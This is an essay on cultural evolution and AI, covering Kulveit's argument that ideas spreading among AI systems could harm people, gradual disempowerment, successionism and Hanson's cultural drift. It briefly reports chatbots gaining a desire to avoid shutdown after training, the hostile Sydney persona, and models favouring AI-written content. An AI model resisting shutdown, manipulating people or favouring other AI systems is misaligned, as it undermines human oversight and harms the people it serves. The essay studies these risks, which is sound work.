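# Cultural evolution in AI systems: whether it could defeat itself, and whether AI could pass on culture better than people do

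## How culture evolves and when it defeats itself

Cultural evolution is change over time in what people learn from one another, such as languages, recipes, tools, norms, beliefs and tastes. Anthropologists, psychologists and economists study it with models adapted from evolutionary biology. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson laid much of the groundwork in the 1980s.

Artificial intelligence now takes part in cultural evolution. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from a vast amount of human writing. People then read what the models write, and later models are trained on it. Some writers expect this loop to favour ideas that harm the people who hold them, or to use up the variety of ideas that culture depends on. Others expect AI to pass on and improve culture better than people can, or hold that the companies building the models decide which ideas the models pass on.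 All of these writers rely on concepts that researchers first developed to study human culture.

### Variation, transmission and selection

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses Richerson and Boyd's definition of culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from other individuals. A cultural variant is one piece of that information, such as an idea, norm, skill or style, that others can copy, change or lose. Its carriers are the people, AI models or groups that hold it and can pass it on.

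Evolution of any kind needs three conditions, which Vallinder illustrates in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* with the example of hunters' arrows. Hunters in one community make arrows of different lengths (variation). Younger hunters learn which length to make from other hunters (transmission, or inheritance). Some lengths bring down more game, so the hunters who use them survive more often and attract more imitators (selection). Over generations, the community's arrows move toward lengths that work, even if nobody deliberately compares them.

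Cultural inheritance differs from genetic inheritance in several ways. People learn not only from their parents but also from other elders, peers and the young, so a useful variant can spread through a population within one generation. Some new variants are copying mistakes, while others are deliberate improvements. Traits also don't have to be copied exactly. A hunter who averages the arrow lengths of the three best hunters he knows inherits something from them without copying any one hunter's arrow.

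Boyd and Richerson also modelled when copying is useful, in work that Vallinder summarises. A population lives in a place that is either wet, where farming is best, or dry, where foraging is best. Each person can watch the weather or copy the previous generation. Personal observation is right on average, but a few rainy years in a dry place will mislead people. Copying corrects such errors unless people have moved to a different environment. If they seldom move, the best rule is to copy most of the time and trust one's own observation only when it is very accurate, but copying is worthless if they move constantly. Copiers depend on other people's observations, so a population in which everyone copied would keep farming through a permanent drought.

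### Whom and what people copy

In conformist copying, people adopt the most common variant more often than its share alone would predict. In Vallinder's example, a shopper finds that three of five websites recommend the same headphones. If such shoppers buy that pair more than 60% of the time, they are conforming. Conforming often works well because, in a settled population, the most common variant tends to be the one that suits local conditions.

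Payoff-biased copying means imitating whoever does best. When results are hard to judge, people fall back on prestige-biased copying, which means imitating those whom others already watch and defer to. People start doing both early in life. In an experiment that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes in *The Secret of Our Success*, 14-month-old German infants watched an adult switch on a lamp with his head. They tended to copy him if he had earlier put shoes on his feet confidently, and tended not to if he had seemed confused and put them on his hands. *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “The Secret Of Our Success”* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) reprints the passage.

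People who imitate a successful person usually cannot tell which habits brought the success, so they copy many of them. Whole groups do the same. Henrich describes how, in 1971, the senior men of Irakia, a village in the New Guinea Highlands, were worried about poor pig production and decided to copy the Fore, a large neighbouring people known for their pigs. The villagers planted more sweet potatoes for fodder, which had an obvious use. They also sang, danced and played flutes to the pigs, though no one tested whether this helped. Production rose in the short term, but Henrich does not know what happened later. Cultural change that spreads because groups copy more successful groups is a form of group selection.

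Finally, some variants spread because of their content. People readily notice and remember information about kinship, reputation, animals and plants. Brinkmann and colleagues note that threatening or disgusting information has an advantage in experiments where each participant passes material on to the next. A variant that spreads for this reason need not be useful to anyone. Variants can survive and spread while making their carriers, or their carriers' group, worse off, so anyone who calls a variant "adaptive" always needs to specify who or what benefits.

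### The Fijian shark taboo

The best-known case of culture that works without anyone knowing why comes from Yasawa Island in Fiji. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied food taboos in three villages where reef fish are the main source of protein. Large predatory fish can carry ciguatera toxins, which cause illness lasting weeks and can harm a foetus or reach an infant through breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58% had had fish poisoning.

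More than 87% of mothers reported that pregnant women must avoid shark, sea turtle, moray eel, barracuda and rock cod, all of which can be toxic. No harmless food came near that level of agreement. The researchers used interviews with 75 women about 269 pregnancies to estimate how often women were poisoned at different times of life. The rate was 7% a year when a woman was neither pregnant nor breastfeeding, 4.3% during pregnancy and 2.7% during breastfeeding. Nausea puts many women off all fish in the first trimester, so the rate for the last 28 weeks of pregnancy is a fairer measure of the taboo's effect. That rate was 4.8%, about 30% below the 7% rate.

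The women could not have worked this out from what they saw. Fewer than 5% mentioned direct experience as a source, and most had learned the taboos from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Many could name a case or two of a baby harmed after a mother broke a taboo, but someone who knew only of those cases would not have avoided shark, as Henrich and Henrich point out in *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations*. When anthropologists pressed for a reason, the women eventually said that the baby would be born with shark skin, according to Slate Star Codex Abridged's (2019) review of Henrich's book.

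Such a rule could arise through selective imitation. Henrich and Henrich imagine 20 foods, ten good and ten bad. Each good food a woman eats makes her slightly more likely to be imitated, through its effect on her health and her children's, and each bad food makes her slightly less likely to be. Over generations, the population moves toward eating the good foods and avoiding the bad ones. The speed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of women avoid a toxic fish, that each learner copies one woman of the previous generation, and that a woman who avoids the fish is 10% more likely to be copied than one who doesn't. The odds of avoidance then grow by 10% each generation, and it takes about 31 generations for half the women to avoid the fish. With an advantage of 1%, it takes nearly 300 generations, and copying errors can easily overwhelm such a weak effect.

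Most learners in the villages never needed to look beyond the family, but almost a quarter of the women also named *yalewa vuku*, "wise women" respected for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. On this theory, a little learning from such women is enough to stop errors from accumulating as mothers pass knowledge to their daughters.

Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that something else about pregnancy and breastfeeding may lower the rate. Nearly every woman keeps the taboos, so the study had no group of taboo-breakers for comparison. The same process also preserves mistakes. A minority of women avoid octopus, even though it is harmless. The researchers suspect that octopus is memorable because it fits no category. When asked, 44% of villagers called it a fish and 39% called it another kind of animal.

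### Four ways for culture to defeat itself

Culture is self-defeating when its spread damages those who carry it, their group, or the process that produces and corrects culture. Writers apply the idea to four different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A variant can kill its carriers and disappear with them. In 1860, explorers who ran out of food in the Australian interior learned from Aboriginal people to make bread from the nardoo plant. They copied the pounding and baking but missed the rest of an elaborate preparation, without which nardoo is indigestible and mildly toxic. They grew weaker as they ate it, some of them died, and their version of the recipe did not spread. Selection removes such variants, so they play little part in the arguments about AI. The exception would be a variant that reached nearly everyone before it harmed them.

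Other variants harm their carriers but still spread. In the early seventeenth century, Portuguese traders took manioc, a root that contains cyanide, from South America to West Africa without the long washing and resting that made it safe. The crop spread fast because it gave high yields on poor soil. Boiling removes the bitter taste and the immediate symptoms, but chronic poisoning appears years later, when nobody connects it with the food. Hundreds of years later, this poisoning is still a serious health problem in Africa, although manioc also fed people where other crops failed, so its carriers may still have gained overall. If a variant shortens the time its carriers have to pass it on by a tenth, but doubles the number of people they convert each year, it reaches 1.8 times as many people as a harmless rival. The argument that culture carried by AI could come to harm people concerns variants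 like these and their virulence, which is the harm a spreading variant does to its carriers.

A variant can also serve individuals while it weakens their group. Vallinder gives the example of nepotism. A clan whose members favour one another gains power inside the tribe, but the tribe as a whole cooperates less well. Selection within the group spreads nepotism, and only competition between groups works against it. The economist Robin Hanson worries about a problem of this type, which he calls cultural drift, where norms and values move away from what keeps a society going. The argument that AI would inherit that fault concerns the same type of problem.

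Lastly, culture can use up the variety or knowledge it depends on. The Kantu, who farm rice in Borneo, tend to copy the plot choices of households that had a good harvest. This habit alone would concentrate the fields in the same places, where one flood could destroy them all. Henrich argues that choosing plots by bird omens protects the Kantu by spreading their choices more or less at random. Knowledge can also be lost. In the Fijian village of Bukama, where about three quarters of adults work at a resort that opened in 1992, no woman named a wise woman as a source of her taboos. Henrich and Henrich suspect that prestige there has shifted to business and predict that, if so, the taboos will erode over a few generations. The argument that reliance on AI reduces cultural variety concerns the same problem, as does research on model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model output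 lose rare content and then quality.

The more hopeful positions address different parts of these worries. The claim that AI could pass on culture better than people do mainly addresses the loss of knowledge. The claim that developers control what models carry is a more basic objection, because if it is true, selection has little room to act on AI in the first place.

### How an AI model takes in culture

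A language model takes in culture through three channels. The first is training on text, in which the model learns to predict the next word. By 2023 some models had trained on hundreds of billions of words, far more than any person could read. The model absorbs facts, styles and biases from this text. Brinkmann and colleagues note that training on text alone was enough to give models a tendency to repeat users' stated views.

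Post-training then shapes how the model behaves as an assistant, including the persona, or character, it presents. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers and the developers adjust the model toward the preferred ones. Brinkmann and colleagues liken the model to a student who offers solutions and the raters to teachers who pick among them. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, propose studying the procedure as cultural selection acting on AI. The raters' choices can favour traits no one intended. After such training, some chatbots expressed stronger political opinions and a greater desire to avoid shutdown.

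The remaining channel is whatever the model reads while it runs: its instructions, the user's messages, documents, messages from other AI agents, and memory files, which are notes that a system saves in one session and loads in another. Reading changes what the model does without changing the model itself. The channels work at very different speeds, of which these are rough orders of magnitude:

| Channel | Time to take in a variant | How long it lasts | Which copies of the model it reaches |
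|---|---|---|---|
| Training on text | Weeks to months | The life of the model | All |
| Post-training | Days to weeks | Until developers change the model again | All |
| Reading while running | Seconds to minutes | One session, or as long as a memory file survives | Those that read the text |

A variant thus spreads fastest through messages between agents, but it is also most easily lost that way. This is the only route that can work without a developer in between. If the text of the exchange later enters a training set, the variant's temporary influence can become lasting.

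### Machine culture and the loop

Brinkmann and colleagues use "machine culture" to mean culture that machines generate or mediate. They argue that AI changes all three parts of cultural evolution at once: variation, transmission and selection.

Their example for variation is the game of Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human player would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. AlphaGo found such moves by playing against itself. Professional play had barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved suddenly, and players also began to find good moves that were neither traditional nor AlphaGo's. Their example for transmission is the chatbot, which passes on recorded knowledge in conversation, much as a teacher would. Their example for selection is the recommender system, which decides which posts or people a user sees. The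 "who to follow" feature on X (formerly Twitter) disproportionately benefited accounts that were already the most popular.

The strongest of this evidence comes from Go, because game records let researchers compare play before and after AI. Most of culture has no such record, and Brinkmann and colleagues list measuring machine influence as an open problem.

Selection also runs in the other direction, since people choose which models to use and which outputs to publish. Together the two directions make a loop:

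people's writing → model → people who use the model → new writing, partly by the model → next model

Han and colleagues describe the same circle. They add that people may put less effort into writing well once AI can do it for them, which would lower the value of the text that later models learn from.

Suppose that 10% of human texts contain a phrase, that a model uses it one and a half times as often as its training texts do, and that models write a fifth of the texts used to train each new model. The first model uses the phrase in 15% of its texts, so 11% of the next training set contains it. If human writers keep to their old habits, the share in the training set levels off at about 11.4%. If they instead come to use the phrase as often as the texts around them do, the share grows by a tenth with each new model and nearly doubles in seven rounds. The difference between the two cases comes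 entirely from how much people copy what they read.

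## The case that culture carried by AI could turn on people

A phrase that spreads between people and models does little harm, but Jan Kulveit, who studies AI risk at Charles University in Prague, thinks far worse things could spread the same way. In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026), he argues that the damage an idea could do to people has always been limited, because ideas depended on people to carry them. AI could end that dependence, which he considers a threat to humanity's existence.

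### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In 1856 a teenage girl in southern Africa named Nongqawuse reported a vision. She said that if the Xhosa people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise from the dead, bring better cattle and drive out the British. Kulveit writes that the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle and that about 40,000 people starved. The historian J. B. Peires gives the same figures in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (1987). He took them from a colonial official's letter, a newspaper and a bishop's account, and they agreed with his own estimates. He adds that about 85% of adult men killed their cattle between April 1856 and May 1857, and that at least another 40,000 people left home to look for food. Almost all the remaining Xhosa land went to white settlers and to African clients of the Cape government.

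The prophecy was easier to believe at the time than it is now. Lungsickness, a cattle disease that arrived by ship in 1853, was destroying whole herds, and nobody could cure it or predict where it would strike. Some owners were already slaughtering their animals before the disease could take them. The Xhosa had also just lost a war in which British troops burned their crops and seized their cattle. *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1986) shows that belief closely followed the disease. Only one Xhosa chiefdom refused entirely to take part, and lungsickness never reached its herds. The chief Feni held out until April 1857, when his own cattle fell ill and he began to kill them, although the prophecy had already failed on four separate dates.

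Nobody believes the prophecy today. Kulveit attributes this to the prophecy destroying the community that believed it, but the history suggests that the survivors also lost faith because they had watched it fail five times. Nongqawuse first promised the resurrection for August 1856. When nothing happened, she and her uncle blamed the minority who had refused to kill their cattle, saying the new cattle could not rise until all the old ones were dead. Peires describes how this excuse kept the movement going through three more failures, until a fifth in May 1857 ended it. By then, about 80% of the Xhosa had starved to death or were wandering in search of food.

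An idea that machines copied would no longer lose its carriers when people died. But people could still see that it had failed if it had promised something they could check.

### The trade-off between harm and spread

Epidemiologists describe a similar limit on disease. A pathogen that kills its hosts too quickly has little time to infect anyone else, which is one reason Ebola spreads less well than COVID. Kulveit argues that the same constraint has applied to culture. The worst ideologies that last tend to harm outsiders, so the community that carries them survives. He thinks people overlook the constraint because they have never seen culture without it. Recipes for Black Forest cake, for example, are never millions of words long or deadly to the cook, though they vary with local ingredients, taste and, lately, how well the cake photographs.

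A small model makes the limit precise. Suppose that each carrier passes a variant to *b* new people a year. Carriers give it up for ordinary reasons, such as boredom or old age, at a yearly rate *m*. Its virulence adds a further rate of loss *v*, because some carriers die or become unable to pass it on. The average carrier then holds the variant for 1/(*m* + *v*) years and converts this many people in total:

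R = b / (m + v)

The variant spreads if its reproduction number, R, is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. If *b* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.1, a mildly harmful variant with *v* = 0.1 has an R of 1.5 and spreads, while one with *v* = 0.4 has an R of 0.6 and dies out. At these rates, no variant with a *v* above 0.2 can last.

Harm can also help a variant spread if it makes carriers recruit harder, as the demands of a strict sect might. Suppose *b* equals the square root of *v*. R is then 0.9 for a nearly harmless variant (*v* = 0.01), about 1.6 at *v* = 0.1, and about 1.3 at *v* = 0.4. R peaks where *v* equals *m*, so selection among people favours moderately harmful variants over those that do almost no harm or a great deal.

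Even without AI, the limit works only when harm stops carriers from spreading the variant. It doesn't hold back variants that harm only bystanders, or that harm carriers only after they have passed the variant on, as with the slow poisoning from badly prepared manioc.

### When ideas no longer need people

The trade-off no longer holds when a pathogen jumps between species. A virus that lives mainly in one species and only occasionally infects another faces no selection pressure to be less harmful to the second. Kulveit expects the same of ideas that come to spread mainly between AI systems. Their persistence would no longer depend on whether people survive, so they could be arbitrarily bad for people.

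In the model, this happens once the average AI carrier passes the variant to more than one other AI system before losing it. Human deaths don't affect that number. For a variant with *v* = 0.4, the number of human carriers would shrink by a fifth each year if it spread only among people. If a stable population of AI carriers also converts 100 people a year, the number of human carriers levels off at 500, and the harm removes 200 of them every year.

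The outcome is less clear-cut when spread between AI systems is too weak to sustain the variant, because it then has to pass through people as well. Suppose each AI carrier converts 0.8 other AI systems and 0.5 people before losing the variant, and each human carrier passes it to AI systems at a rate of 0.1 a year. A variant that neither population could sustain alone can now survive by moving between them. It survives if the number of people each AI carrier converts, multiplied by the number of AI systems each human carrier converts, exceeds (1 − R among people) × (1 − R among AI systems). At *v* = 0.4, the product is 0.10 and the threshold is 0.08, so the variant spreads. At *v* = 0.9, the product is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.14, so it dies out.

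| Carriers | v = 0.1 | v = 0.4 | v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | Spreads | Dies out | Dies out |
| People and AI, with R of 0.8 among AI systems | Spreads | Spreads | Dies out |
| People and AI, with R above 1 among AI systems | Spreads | Spreads | Spreads |

Kulveit's example of an idea moving between people and AI is harmless. In May 2024, Google's AI advised people whose cheese slid off their pizza to add glue to the sauce. The advice came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. Kulveit says the article had entered the training data, but the systems may instead have read it while answering, in which case the loop needed no training. Either way, a person carried the recipe from one AI answer to the next, so the case belongs in the middle row of the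 table. It shows that AI can keep a variant in circulation that people would not have settled on alone, but not that AI systems can do so without human help.

In the bottom row, where AI systems sustain a variant by themselves, selection against harm to people disappears, but nothing in the model creates selection *for* harm. A deadly variant and a harmless one do equally well if AI systems copy them equally often. Selection would favour harm only if the harm itself helped the variant to spread.

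Kulveit suggests that successful variants could convince people to pour resources into spreading them through AI, for instance by paying for the computers that run more carriers. He considers this more plausible than direct self-destruction on the Xhosa pattern. If they do, a weaker form of the old limit returns, because bankrupt donors have nothing to give. Someone who gives a tenth of their income for thirty years gives three times as much as someone who gives everything for one year and is ruined. As long as AI systems needed people's money, selection would favour variants that took only what people could keep giving.

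### How people could lose their hold on culture

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument about culture part of a larger one. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without people. Firms needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. AI could take over these roles one at a time, without any sudden seizure of power, and people would lose influence as they lost the roles.

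In culture, people exert some of that influence deliberately, through schools, criticism and decisions about what to publish. The rest arose unintentionally, through group selection. Communities with useful practices flourished, and those with ruinous ones tended to lose out to their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues call this an imperfect guardrail. The printing press and the camera changed how culture spread, but people still did the thinking. AI is the first technology that could replace human thought at every step, including deciding what is worth passing on.

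People would have reasons to go along with this. AI companions can offer patience and affection that many people struggle to find elsewhere, and AI can cheaply produce stories or lessons for a single person. As more culture runs through AI, avoiding AI becomes lonelier. Societies have had decades to grow wary of spam and online radicalisation, but little time to learn which of the new AI products are dangerous.

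Kulveit and colleagues expect that once AI systems help choose what spreads, cultural variants will become more common if AI can easily understand and transmit them, or if they benefit AI systems. Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this material became available as training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour even in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney did little harm. Developers usually modify their public models to stop it from appearing, so companies can still suppress a variant that AI reproduces easily.

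There is more direct evidence that AI systems' choices depend on who wrote a text. In posts about a study in the journal *PNAS*, Kulveit (2025) reported that language models consistently preferred products, academic papers and films when another language model had written the description. If AI assistants do people's shopping and reading, this preference would give AI-written material an advantage unrelated to what people want. However, a preference for AI-written descriptions need not favour ideas that hurt anyone.

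Kulveit and colleagues treat speed as a separate danger. Even if only people selected and carried culture, AI could generate and test variants so quickly that it found more compelling conspiracy theories, or better ways to exploit human biases, before societies learned to resist them.

They describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, human culture flourishes but matters less. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who can now produce more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely than before, yet remain marginal in the states where they live. In the worse outcome, people can neither follow nor benefit from a culture that AI systems make mainly for one another, and people become a resource for ideologies in contests they barely understand. Only the worse outcome depends on removing the limit that ended the Xhosa prophecy.

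### Why people might welcome AI successors

Some people in technology believe that AI should replace humanity, or that it inevitably will and that this is no tragedy. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit calls this view successionism and asks why it might spread, leaving aside for most of the essay whether it is true. ("Memetics" is the study of ideas as things that copy themselves.)

He answers that it relieves cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that it could end in catastrophe, but they also want to think of themselves as good. People outside the laboratories face related tensions. They may grieve at the prospect of becoming obsolete, dread extinction, fear ending up on the losing side of history, or find the warnings hard to reconcile with centuries in which technology mostly made life better.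 A story in which AI's builders are heroes, history is on their side and the future is good would ease all these tensions.

Kulveit argues that the parts of such a story are already in circulation. One is the view that humans are cruel and irrational, which makes their loss seem smaller. Another extends arguments against racism and cruelty to animals, so that preferring humans to machines looks like prejudice. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as "mind children", natural heirs to the people who made them. Others present the outcome as inevitable.

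AI personas that win attention and money by claiming to be conscious, including the "spiral" personas that some users have encountered, could also help spread the idea that AI deserves moral consideration. Companies often counteract this by instructing their assistants to deny that they are conscious. Kulveit considers the overall effect unclear.

Researchers could test this explanation. If successionism spreads because it relieves tension, it should be most common among people closest to AI development and become more common as powerful AI approaches. Kulveit quotes prominent technologists, but the quotations show only that the ideas exist, not who holds them or why. He also recognises that milder beliefs relieve the same tension, such as the belief that the risk is low or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. He regards successionism as one of the less common results.

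The fact that a belief relieves tension is also no evidence for or against it. In the debate under a later post, *Alignment and Succession*, one participant defends a version of successionism on its merits, comparing it to replacing some poor forests with a much better one while keeping variety. Explaining such a person's belief by dissonance would require showing that the tension, not the argument, persuaded them. Opposing AI succession can make people feel heroic too. Kulveit says he thinks successionism is false and dangerous, and he hopes that knowing about the pressure to believe it will act as a weak "antibody".

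If he is right about the danger, successionism could do its damage even if only people carried it. Believing it does people very little harm today, so *v* is close to zero while it spreads, and the harm would arrive only after people had handed over power. A commenter on *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* argued that an idea spreads more slowly when people can see that a person or group suffered after adopting it. This doesn't slow ideas that the whole world adopts at once, or ideas that do no immediate damage.

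### Indifference, social media and AI advisers

Other commenters on the Xhosa post disputed the argument itself. One thought it implied that world culture should have evolved to be as incompatible as possible with Xhosa survival, since most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa carriers. Yet, the commenter observed, there are now more than nine million Xhosa. Another replied that such ideas should be neutral toward the Xhosa, since killing them would give an idea no advantage.

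The model supports the reply, but indifference can still do great damage. The settlers who took Xhosa land and the troops who burned Xhosa crops acted on ideas whose survival did not depend on the Xhosa. Those ideas did not evolve toward exterminating the Xhosa, but the Xhosa still lost nearly everything they had.

Another commenter asked why culture among AI systems should help AI or persuade people. The variants that spread most might be whatever language models tend to repeat, however strange. The commenter noted that human culture is often only loosely tied to its carriers' welfare. Toxic immortality elixirs survived for centuries in China, and handwashing became widespread only recently. If AI culture were as loosely tied to AI's interests, its variants might be so well suited to spreading among AI systems that they would spread poorly among people.

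The danger therefore depends on harmful variants developing among AI systems and then passing to people, as another commenter on *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* pointed out. The advice to put glue on pizza passed to people because it sounded like something a person might say. The commenter at first thought that only AI's power to persuade mattered, but partly changed their mind after comparing three cases. A human sect could not develop a text that drove every reader to suicide, because its members would die first. An isolated AI model might write such a text, but it would go no further than its first reader. AI systems that shared texts could pass one on and make it more harmful over many rounds.

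That last case also requires that a text's success with human readers affect whether AI systems keep copying it. Systems that copied texts for unrelated reasons would have no tendency to make them more persuasive to people.

Social media is a partial test. One commenter argued that platforms already spread ideas whether or not the believers are sane or powerful, and that the results, though sometimes bad, have not threatened humanity's survival. The commenter put the chance of a version that would threaten it at perhaps 10%, assuming people have advanced AI advisers that do what their users intend. Without such advisers, they expected things to go wrong whether or not harmful ideas were a threat.

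The comparison with social media shows that letting machines choose what people see has not been fatal so far. It tells us less about what happens when machines pass on ideas themselves, because people still do much of the writing and sharing on social media, and people ruined by an idea tend to stop taking part. The commenter allowed for this by listing the need for human authors as a possible difference.

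AI advisers are a more promising defence, though not a complete one. The commenter hoped that advisers at about human level would protect people before much more persuasive systems arrived. But advisers carry culture too, and one that learned from the same texts as the systems it is meant to guard against may hold the same variant. Consulting it would then increase a person's exposure. Advisers should be most useful against claims that they can check, such as a promise that the dead will rise in August. They are less obviously useful for deciding what to value. A different commenter would rather hold the values of AI systems fixed, so that culture among them could not drift.

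### Money, votes and the goals behind them

Commenters often complained that the argument was too abstract. When asked for concrete cases, Kulveit said people might decide that AIs are humanity's rightful successors and give them resources. They might also plug themselves into machines that produce constant pleasure, or accept ever tighter limits on their freedom in the name of preventing harm. He also included a story by the commenter JennaS in which people are persuaded to "upload" themselves, replacing their bodies with computer copies of their minds.

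The most substantial objection is based on the absence of force in these cases. The AI researcher Tom Davidson, whom a commenter on *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* quotes at length, accepts that an anti-human ideology would no longer lose out through the deaths of the groups producing it, but he expects it to lose for lack of customers. He thinks humans, who have strong instincts not to die, will own enormous wealth and prefer AI systems that are good for them. Even culture that passes only between AI systems would therefore face indirect pressure to be good for people, at least where people can understand what it does. Another commenter made a similar case from Belgium, arguing that savings, welfare, police and elections there would protect people even if their work became worthless.

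Kulveit replied that wealth does not protect people from ideas, because culture helps set the goals they use their wealth to pursue. He gave the example of Elon Musk, who holds beliefs that Kulveit finds weird despite his fortune. Votes do not protect people from ideas either. If the Xhosa had held a vote, he writes, they would have voted to kill the cattle, which is plausible given that 85% of adult men did kill them. He also argues that the danger does not require superhuman persuasion. The philosopher Will MacAskill is not superhumanly persuasive, but he helped build a movement that convinced many people to devote careers and fortunes to unselfish causes. Kulveit expects advanced AI to be at least as good at this as MacAskill.

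The reply is convincing about goals, but the cattle-killing fits it less well than he suggests. The Xhosa still wanted to live, with healthy herds and freedom from the British, but the prophecy misled them about how to get these things. The instincts Davidson describes were at work throughout, and the movement ended when the prediction had failed too often. Money and votes protect reasonably well against such errors if people can find out in time. They protect less well against a change in what people want, because events can't prove a goal false as they can a prediction.

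The commenter from Belgium also questioned how much such changes matter. One of the commenter's scenarios is set in a future where people own stars. Amy leaves most of her wealth to an upload of herself, which modifies itself into something she would never have endorsed. Bob, who is more cautious, settles his planets with ordinary, happy people. Charles does the same, but rearranges his stars to support a hundred times as many planets. If Amy's result is worth nothing and Bob's is worth 1, then Charles's is worth 100. The gap between Charles and Bob is 99 times the gap between Bob and Amy, so the commenter sees Amy's fate as one poor use of resources among many. In this scenario, each person's choice is separate. But a variant that spreads could lead most people to choose as Amy did, and few would still think anything had gone wrong.

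Kulveit expects that such a loss would probably feel fine to the people living through it, because by then their culture would include arguments that handing the future to AI was moral progress. They would feel just as content if it really were progress, so they would need a standard other than their own satisfaction to tell the difference.

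## The case that AI would inherit a fault in human cultural evolution

The economist Robin Hanson worries that people won't let culture evolve among AI systems, whereas Kulveit fears what it could become if it did. Hanson thinks human culture has already lost the process that kept its norms and values workable, and that AI made to share those norms and values would inherit the problem.

### Features that a whole culture has to share

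In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson told the podcaster Ivan that the trouble with cultural evolution lies in features that people can't change on their own. Technology and business practice, by contrast, are improving at record rates, because one firm can try a new method and others can copy it if it pays.

Hanson compares these to the features that define a species. Animals that mate must share a basic body plan, so the plan can't vary much within the species. It evolves mainly because some species split and multiply while others die out. Companies have such features too. If a company requires everyone to document their work in a certain way, no employee can try another way, and the rule is tested only when the whole company competes with its rivals. His example among nations is paid organ donation, which only Iran allows. It could spread if Iran did so well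 that other countries copied it, but people elsewhere can't try it on their own.

Hanson thinks this selection *of* cultures matters more than selection *within* them. He points out that more of today's life descends from species in small, fragmented habitats, such as coral reefs and rivers, than from species in large ones. Industries with many small firms also innovate more than industries with a few big ones. When Ivan asked how large the difference was for species, Hanson said only that it was substantial.

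Ivan also doubted that cultures have boundaries as clear as those between species. For example, the finance departments of two companies may learn more from each other than from their own companies' engineers. Hanson replied that every behaviour has its own scale. A family can change some behaviours alone, while others need a company, a nation or the whole world to change together. He worries about the behaviours with the largest scale, which tend to be moral and legal.

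### What changed after 1700

Cultures have to keep up with changing conditions. Hanson names four things that determine whether they can, and argues that all four have got worse in the past three centuries.

| | Around 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | One or two hundred nations, whose elites largely share one culture |
| Selection among them | Strong, through famine, war and disease | Weak, mostly through slow differences in birth rates |
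| Time for the world economy to double | About 1,000 years | Less than 20 years |
| Change inside each culture | Slow and mostly unintended | Fast and often deliberate |

Nation-states started the loss of cultural variety by pressing peasant communities to share a language, a religion and a market. Hanson accepts that food, clothing and holidays still differ, but he counts only differences that affect which cultures last. He would not count the difference between Star Trek and Star Wars fans, who live much the same lives, but he would count it as a difference if Harry Potter fans all gave up having children.

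Hanson calls changes in norms "drift" even though activists and youth movements make them on purpose. He uses the word because these movements aren't guided by what would help a society last, so their changes are close to random in how they affect its survival.

### Why selection needs variety

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, makes the argument more exact. It divides the change in how common a norm is into a part that comes from differences between groups and a part that comes from change inside them:

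change in average share = Cov(*w*, *p*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*p*) / *w̄*

Here *p* is the share of a group's members who hold the norm, *w* is the factor by which the group grows in a generation, *w̄* is the average of those factors, and Δ*p* is the change in that share within the group. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if groups with more holders grow faster. E is the average over groups.

For example, two groups of 100 people might each have a norm that helps the group but takes effort to follow, so the share of people who hold it falls by 5 percentage points a generation in both. At the start, 20 people hold it in the first group and 80 in the second. Over one generation, the first group stays the same size and the second grows to 120. Now 15% of the first group (15 people) and 75% of the second (90 people) hold the norm, so its overall share has fallen from 50% to 47.7% (105 of 220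 people).

| Shares holding the norm | Growth factors | Gain between groups | Loss inside groups | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 1.0 and 1.2 | +2.7 points | −5 points | −2.3 points |
| 20% and 80% | 1.0 and 2.0 | +10 points | −5 points | +5 points |
| 45% and 55% | 1.0 and 2.0 | +1.7 points | −5 points | −3.3 points |

If the better group doubles, selection more than makes up for the loss within groups. But the same doubling can't make up for that loss when the groups are nearly alike, because the added people hold the norm about as often as everyone else. Hanson argues that peace and wealth have reduced the differences in how fast groups grow, and that the spread of a single elite culture has made their norms more alike.

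Even in the successful case, the average doesn't keep rising. If both groups carry on in the same way, it rises from 50% to 55% and then 58%, barely changes in the third generation, and falls in the fourth. By then nearly everyone belongs to the faster-growing group, so there is little difference left for selection to act on. For selection to keep working, new groups that differ have to keep forming. Hanson expects any culture that replaces the present one to have the same problem once it, too, becomes rich and uniform.

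### Falling fertility

Hanson came to this subject through birth rates. Standard growth models predict that innovation will slow to a stop if population keeps falling, so he wanted to know why people were having fewer children. He found about half a dozen cultural trends that contribute, including later parenthood and the expectation that parents give each child a lot of attention. He was puzzled that so many trends pushed in the same direction, which a general failure in how norms evolve would explain.

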